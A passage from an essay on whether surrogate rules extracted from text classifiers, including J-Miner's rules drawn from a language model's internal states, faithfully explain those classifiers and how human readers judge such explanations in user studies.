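Here h is the list of numbers at one position in one layer. J estimates how a change in h would affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Norm rescales the result, and U scores each vocabulary entry. If "bad" gets one of the highest scores, the internal state is in some sense close to "bad", whether or not the text contains that word.

J-Miner then chooses variables and fits a rule as follows:

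1. Record the three highest-scoring entries at each position in the later layers.
2. Treat each entry as a variable that is on for a text if it appears anywhere in these records.
3. Discard label words such as "positive" and "toxic", and variables that are on in fewer than 3% of the texts used to build the rule.
4. Rank the rest by the difference between how often they are on when the classifier gives one label and how often when it gives the other.
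5. Take the top K variables and fit a weight to each, using logistic regression on the classifier's labels.

If "bad" appears in 60% of the texts that the classifier labels negative and 10% of those it labels positive, the difference between the two rates is 0.5. The best rule using only "bad" then has a balanced fidelity of 1/2 + 0.5/2 = 75%.

The finished rule adds the weights of the variables that are on to a constant and gives one label if the total is positive. Gao and colleagues also fitted ordinary logical rules with at most five conditions. These were somewhat less faithful than the weighted rules on all six of their two-label tasks.

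They tested J-Miner on classifiers they made by training a 0.8-billion-parameter language model on each task. The table gives the fidelity on new texts.

| Task | 1 internal variable | 16 internal variables | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
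| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

Always giving the classifier's most common label would score between 50% and 57%. Allowing more words from the text doesn't close the gap. On five of the tasks, 16 internal variables reached 91.6%, while 32 words reached 74.6%. The sarcasm task is excluded because it had too few common words for this comparison.

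Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the variables don't simply repeat a decision the model had already made. At layer 14, the position where the model eventually gives its answer matched the final label on only 55–60% of texts for sentiment, film reviews and toxicity. Rules using the internal states for the text itself at that layer already had 83–89% fidelity.

The names of the variables can be misleading. A variable that was on shared its name with a word in the text in only 9.8% of cases on average. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "soooo" turned on the variable "amazing". The variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it, and the rule correctly copied the negative label. Someone who read "amazing" as a word in the message, or as an opinion the model had detected, would misunderstand the rule.

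### Does the classifier rely on these variables?

Taking variables from inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses them. Gao and colleagues tested whether it does by deleting words. For each text, they found the variable that contributed most to the rule's score and deleted the words where it had appeared. They then checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicts for turning that variable off, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random words.

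In one comment, the variable "hate" appeared at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words lowered the classifier's toxicity score from +7.00 to −6.13, which reversed the label. Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the label as toxic.

Averaged across the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction in 61% of the texts, compared with 48% for random deletions, a difference of 12.45 percentage points. The difference was significant in every task, but for film reviews the prediction was right only 51% of the time. The test covered only texts that met certain conditions; 219 of the 600 toxicity texts did.

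These results show that the words behind a variable affect the classifier more predictably than random words do. They don't show that the classifier relies on the variable itself, because deleting a word can change several variables at once. A direct test would change one variable inside the model and keep the rest of its internal state fixed.

Other variables gave about the same fidelity as J-Miner's. Across four tasks, J-Miner's translation averaged 89.9%, compared with 90.8% for a simpler translation without J and 91.7% for features from a separately trained network. J-Miner's advantage was readability, since 63 of its 64 variables were complete English words, compared with 24 of 64 for the simpler translation. As with the emotion rules, high fidelity didn't show which of several sets of variables the classifier relied on.

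The weights in the rule are even less specific to the classifier. When Gao and colleagues kept the 16 variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels, fidelity was 88.7%, almost the same as the 88.8% for weights fitted to the classifier's labels. This is not surprising, since the two sets of labels agree on about 92% of texts, but it means the weights could reflect the task as much as the classifier's way of doing it.

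### A better copy with worse variables

Another experiment with J-Miner gives the clearest evidence that copying a classifier's decisions differs from copying its reasons. To use the rules without running the original classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a small language model, the reader, to guess from a text which of the 16 variables would be on. They then gave the unchanged rule these guesses in place of the real values.

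One version of the reader was trained only to guess the variables. Another had extra training in which it also learned to predict the classifier's output. The table compares the two versions. F1 measures how well each one reconstructed the variables.

| Source of the variables | Fidelity, six tasks | F1, six tasks | Fidelity, sarcasm | F1, sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 88.8% | – | 75.0% | – |
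| Reader | 91.1% | .686 | 84.8% | .466 |
| Reader with extra training | 93.3% | .655 | 89.3% | .363 |

The extra training made the decisions more faithful but the variables less faithful. Even the ordinary reader, which predicted all 16 variables correctly for only 18% of texts, copied decisions better than the rule did with the real variables.

Because the rule is imperfect, a reader's wrong guess about whether a variable is on can make the rule match the classifier. Suppose "amazing" has a weight of +1.5, "bad" has −1, the constant is zero, and both variables are on in a text that the classifier labels negative. The rule's score is 0.5, so it wrongly predicts "positive". If the reader misses "amazing", they describe the classifier's internal state less accurately, but the score becomes −1 and the rule matches the classifier's decision.

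When the guesses changed the rule's score, they systematically moved it towards the classifier's label, 86% of the time for the ordinary reader and 91% for the reader with extra training. Someone choosing between the two readers by fidelity alone would pick the one that describes the classifier's internal states less accurately.

### Why the concept gap remains

Better rules can't narrow the concept gap, because a classifier that detects property news instead of regret will keep doing so no matter what rules someone extracts from it.

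Editing the rules to include more suitable words shifts the problem without solving it. For example, the topic detector from the test with property and shipping articles gives the target label to all property news. The table shows how three possible rules would perform on equal numbers of the four kinds of article.

| The rule gives the target label if the article ... | Agreement with the topic detector | Agreement with human readers |
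|---|---|---|
| is about property | 100% | 50% |
| is about property and expresses regret | 75% | 75% |
| expresses regret | 50% | 100% |

The last rule detects regret best but explains the classifier worst. Each improvement to its words seems to remove a concept gap but opens a surrogate gap of the same size. Copying the classifier perfectly doesn't help either, because rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the classifier. J-Miner's rules show this on a smaller scale. They repeated the error on 66% of the 281 texts that the classifiers had labelled wrongly.

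Better rules can reveal a concept gap more reliably. Sushil and colleagues also trained a network to recognise patients with sepsis from their hospital discharge notes. Using gradients, they extracted 16 rules with a fidelity of 97.9%, compared with 825 rules with a fidelity of 61.7% without gradients. The first rule assigned the label "septic" if the phrase "sepsis major surgical" was highly important. The network relied on diagnoses that doctors had already written down, which appeared in 70% of the notes for septic patients.

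That shortcut probably raised the rules' fidelity, since a network that relies on one word is easy to copy. When Sushil and colleagues used other notes, where only 17% of septic cases mentioned sepsis, fidelity fell to 77.3% and the number of rules rose to 196.

To fix the shortcut, they suggested removing the direct mentions from the notes and retraining the network. If the emotion SVM had learned that property news means regret, it would also need to be trained differently, perhaps with one of the methods that discourage topical shortcuts. If the clustering had given property articles the wrong labels, someone would first have to read and relabel them.

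## Do such rules warn their readers or mislead them?

People retrain a classifier or relabel its articles only after they suspect a fault, and the four emotion rules did raise a suspicion. Diederich writes that the extraction "could be considered a success" because it revealed a possible confusion between topic and emotion. But he also concedes that the rules point only indirectly to what the SVM uses, and he proposes semantic comprehensibility as a criterion because the rules explain so little to a user.

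### Odd words as a useful warning

The emotion SVM's error and precision gave no cause for concern, and a developer with only those figures might well have used it. But the rules contained the word "estate", which raised the question of whether the SVM was recognising property news.

This fits an aim that Diederich takes from earlier work on neural networks, which is to let an experienced user predict from the rules where a classifier will fail. Someone who sees "estat" can predict trouble with regret in shipping news, then check some shipping articles. The prediction may be wrong, but checking it takes little effort compared with the harm of relying on a faulty classifier.

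Ribeiro and colleagues make the same argument for explanations of single decisions. They mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the label. This correlation is very hard to spot in the raw data or the predictions, but an ID number would stand out in an explanation. They also cite a study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing the serious problems in its data.

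Rudin (2018), a leading critic of surrogates, accepts part of this argument. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* discusses a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up the word "portable" on the images, which referred to the type of x-ray machine. Rudin would have preferred a readable model, but thinks that even a surrogate would have exposed the problem.

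### Odd words as a false alarm

Odd-looking rules are a less useful warning if they can also be extracted from good classifiers. In the emotion study, the tree learner could use only the 200 most frequent stems, and the researchers had deleted the label words. The rules might therefore have looked odd even if the SVM recognised emotion.

Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that the SVM detects topic or emotion. Let t be the probability that a topic detector yields odd-looking rules, and e the probability that an emotion detector does. After seeing odd rules, the reader should believe that

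P(topic detector | odd rules) = t / (t + e)

If t is 80% and e is 40%, the result is 67%, which is high enough to justify checking the classifier but not to reach a conclusion about it. If the rules contained only words that the classifier relies on, e might be 5%, and the result would be 94%. The possibility of a surrogate gap weakens the warning, but the warning is still useful.

Diederich is similarly cautious. He speaks of "some indication" that the SVM classified by topic, and says the missing emotion words do not prove that it failed. He recommends reading the rules alongside the SVM's test results.

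Rudin's example of what can happen without such caution is ProPublica's analysis of the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation built a linear surrogate for COMPAS that depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and it publicly accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case ProPublica accused COMPAS of a dependence that only the surrogate had.

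### What semantic comprehensibility requires

Diederich lists semantic comprehensibility as a yes-or-no property of a rule set rather than something to measure. At one point he writes that a rule set is semantically comprehensible if it is minimal, its rules are concise, and they come from an SVM trained on data with many inputs. The four emotion rules seem to meet that description, yet his summary table marks them "No". In practice, he judges them by whether their words make sense for the task.

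Diederich writes that in many ways the user decides which rule set has value, depending on what they need to know. He also quotes Alison Cawsey, who studied explanatory dialogues and defined an explanation as complete when the hearer is satisfied and understands. But a hearer can be satisfied with a false explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish an explanation's *faithfulness* (how accurately it reflects the way a model reaches its decisions) from its *plausibility* (how convincing people find it). The table applies this distinction to the emotion SVM.

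| | The rules test for "disappointed" | The rules test for "estat" |
|---|---|---|
| The SVM relies on "disappointed" | justified trust | false alarm |
| The SVM relies on "estat" | false reassurance | justified warning |

A reader of the rules knows which column applies but not which row. Semantic comprehensibility favours the left column, whatever the SVM relies on.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that false reassurance may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation.

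Measuring whether explanations improve people's work doesn't show whether they describe the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the right predictions more often and perform better, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model made its decisions.

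They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given task or type of input than demand perfection, because every explanation simplifies and someone can nearly always find a case where it fails.

### Choosing the rules that sound right

Preferring sensible words can hide a concept gap even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose an SVM detects property news and flags 200 of 1,000 articles. "Estate" occurs in 198 of the flagged articles and 8 of the others, while "disappointed" occurs in 180 and 10, respectively. A rule that tests for "estate" has a fidelity of (198 + 792)/1,000 = 99%, and one that tests for "disappointed" has (180 + 790)/1,000 = 97%.

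Someone who values semantic comprehensibility might give up two percentage points of fidelity for the second rule. Readers of that rule would conclude that the SVM recognises regret, and would have no reason to test it on shipping news.

The risk grows with the number of rule sets on offer. Two of Diederich's ten boosted trees, for example, used only stems that he considered emotional. If each rule set has a probability q of looking sensible, the probability that at least one of k sets does is

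1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose q is 20% for a topic detector and 60% for an emotion detector, matching the figures for odd rules above. Seeing one sensible-looking rule set then lowers the probability that the SVM detects topic from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. But if someone extracts ten sets and shows the reader only the most sensible one, that set will look sensible 89% of the time for a topic detector and almost always for an emotion detector. The probability of a topic detector then falls only to 47%, so the sensible words provide almost no reassurance.

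This calculation treats the ten sets as independent, but rule sets from one classifier usually resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller. Researchers could avoid this kind of selection by choosing the extraction procedure in advance and showing readers every rule set.

### Should the classifier itself be readable?

Rudin would not use surrogates for important decisions, so she would not have to choose between rule sets. She argues that a surrogate that agrees with a classifier 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and that users can't tell which cases those are. If the surrogate described the classifier's calculations perfectly, the classifier would be unnecessary. Using a surrogate also makes troubleshooting harder, because there are two models to check.

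She adds that a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly with the model may use "completely different features", so it should not count as an explanation. She suggests calling it a summary of predictions or a trend. For the emotion SVM, this would change the claim from "the SVM chose this label because the article mentions estates" to "articles with this label tend to mention estates". The second claim can be true even if the SVM ignores the word.

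Rudin proposes instead training a model that people can read from the start. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks enter each of 130 inputs wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain an error.

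The method behind such lists looks for the model that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to correct at least 1% of the training examples to earn its place.

Rudin's approach would have had a clear advantage in the emotion study. A tree trained directly on the labels of the 734 training articles would have had about 187 positive examples, compared with the eight that the SVM supplied in set B. There would also have been no surrogate gap, because the rules would have been the classifier. If the rules had tested for "estat", that test could not have come from the extraction method. The concept gap might have remained, because the tree would have learned from the same doubtful labels.

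A linear SVM can be read without a second model, since anyone can look up its weights and add up the contributions to a decision. But the emotion SVM could use 6,484 stems, and Ribeiro and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly. They also say that linear models with only 5 to 10 features are unsuitable for text.

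The penalty on size shows why short models have trouble with text. With 734 training articles and λ = 0.01, each additional rule has to correct the classification of at least eight articles. If "unfortunately" occurs in only five, a rule that requires the word can correct at most five, so it is left out no matter how clearly the word expresses regret. A smaller λ would let in the word, but also many others, making the model harder to read.

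Rudin's definitions allow this objection. She counts any function too complicated for a person to comprehend as a black box, which would include an SVM with thousands of visible weights. She also says each field needs its own definition of interpretability, and she limits her strongest claim about accuracy to structured data. Her argument is therefore a good reason to try a readable text classifier first, but that classifier may not be accurate enough. If it isn't, people will still want a summary of the larger model.

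Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers have to test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". For example, some researchers had treated attention weights, which set how much a neural network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation. Later studies cast doubt on whether these weights reflect how the network reaches its decisions.

### Whom did the law students trust?

These arguments depend partly on how people react to explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether 41 law students, all with at least some knowledge of bail decisions, would trust their bail classifier enough to deploy it. They showed each student either the classifier itself or one of three rule sets that copied it.

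| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Earlier jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| First rule set | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
| Second rule set | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Third rule set | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

Readers' trust depended on the words in the rules. The second rule set had the highest fidelity of the three, but its readers trusted the classifier least. That was the right reaction, since few students trusted the classifier when they saw it directly. The reasons they gave mostly concerned race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani had told the students beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations, but most readers of the first and third rule sets still trusted the classifier.

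The groups were small. The percentages fit counts of 1 of 11, 7 of 10, 1 of 10 and 8 of 9, which account for 40 of the 41 students. On these counts, 15 of the 19 students who saw no mention of race and gender trusted the model, compared with 2 of the 21 who did. If the mention made no difference, such an uneven split would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times. The difference between 70% and 88% is much less certain, because one at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

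In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different views of the classifier, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that readers do better when they can ask about a feature the first explanation left out.

### Readers who found the fault

Ribeiro and colleagues report more encouraging results from online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. The workers saw explanations from the two newsgroup SVMs, one of which relied on message headers, and had to pick the SVM that would work better in the real world. They saw six messages, with up to six highlighted words per explanation. The study tested four ways of choosing the messages and words, each with 100 people, and most people picked the better SVM with all four.

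Other workers improved the worse SVM by marking words for deletion. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the SVM without the words each person had marked. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten resulting SVMs, and another such round produced 250 SVMs. Average accuracy rose on web pages about religion, which the workers had never seen. Each chain of three people took about 11 minutes in total. With the better method of choosing messages, each chain removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

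In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the decisive parts of each image highlighted.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
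| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and 12 had already thought of snow. They answered the same questions twice about the same photographs, so some may have changed their minds simply because they had more time to think. Because every student judged a bad classifier, the experiment can't show whether similar highlights would have made them distrust a good one.

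Readers' judgements about odd words help only if the classifier uses those words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on simple classifiers that used at most ten words to classify each book or DVD review. On average, their explanations recovered more than 90% of these words. Without such a test, the readers' agreement would show only that the words looked irrelevant to them.

### Readers who did not know what to look for

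Readers did worse in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with a planted signal, such as a text tag or a striped pattern, that always appeared with one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

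Adebayo and colleagues then asked two hundred people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would), and told only some of them that there might be a misleading signal. Participants saw highlighted pixels, scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts, the most influential training images, or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

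| Explanation | Normal, not told | Faulty, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody in the "not told" groups definitively rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations still had some effect, because people who saw highlighted pixels or named concepts rated it 3, one point lower than the normal classifier. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who hesitates may still deploy the classifier.

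Only the people who knew about possible signals and saw named concepts gave the faulty classifier a median rating below 3. Testing with named concepts requires someone to name the suspicious concept first, so it is better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. Highlighted pixels also caused false alarms, because they often marked the planted tag even when the classifier didn't rely on it.

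*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It suggests that some explanations may reveal shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Both works mainly concern images, where a reader has to interpret a highlighted region. A rule contains the word itself, so an odd word should be easier to spot.

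### What makes a text explanation convincing?

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, studied explanations of a linear SVM for film reviews, a model much closer to the one in the emotion study. The SVM used the 10,000 most common words and labelled 86.3% of test reviews correctly. Forty-two people saw four types of explanation, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and chose the one they trusted most, which gave 39 valid choices.

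| Explanation | What it covers | Average satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights from a logistic regression surrogate | all reviews | 3.04 | 27 |
| Rules from a decision tree surrogate | all reviews | 2.96 | 9 |
| Word weights from LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues | one review | 2.55 | 2 |
| Rules from Anchors, which looks for conditions that nearly settle the label | a group of similar reviews | 2.62 | 1 |

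In a separate test with 10,000 words, the logistic regression had a fidelity of 99%, compared with 76% for the decision tree. So in this case, the explanation people trusted most also matched the SVM more closely. But the survey questions didn't include how well each explanation matched the SVM. Cesarini and colleagues found that respondents cared about "semantic correctness", meaning that the words made sense for the text.

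Some readers who preferred the decision tree said that its words were "really related to the movie". This suggests that the words are topical, but not that they express an opinion. A classifier that rated films by genre could produce an explanation full of such words, and these readers might trust it for the same reason.

Cesarini and colleagues also timed people as they judged whether a review was positive, with and without explanations. Anchors saved the most time, even though only one person trusted them most. These times measure how quickly people classify a review themselves, not how well they notice what is wrong with the SVM.

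### When readers notice

Readers can't notice the problem, however carefully they read, if the extraction method leaves the revealing word out of the explanation. The law students reacted strongly when the rules mentioned race or gender, but most of those who saw rules without them trusted the classifier.

The reader also has to recognise that the word is out of place. Workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study could do this with message headers because the headers plainly had nothing to do with religion. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had more trouble unless someone had told them about possible signals, which suggests that prior knowledge helps. Comparing the two studies can't prove this, because they differ in too many other ways.

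It also helps if readers have to consider how the classifier works. Participants in the wolf experiment saw two of the classifier's mistakes and had to say how it told the animals apart. Cesarini and colleagues asked participants which explanation they trusted for a given label. This may have encouraged participants to look for words that suited the review.

The emotion rules met these conditions unusually well. They contained "estat", and almost anyone can see that a word about property doesn't describe an emotion. If the label had been "boom", few readers would have questioned the same rules, although the labels would have been just as doubtful.

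Even a reader who notices an odd word can explain it away, as Diederich and Dillon did with their story of a housing oversupply. Readers can guard against this by writing down the words they expect for the labelled concept before looking at the rules. "Estat" would hardly have been on such a list for regret, so the housing story would have been easier to recognise as an afterthought.
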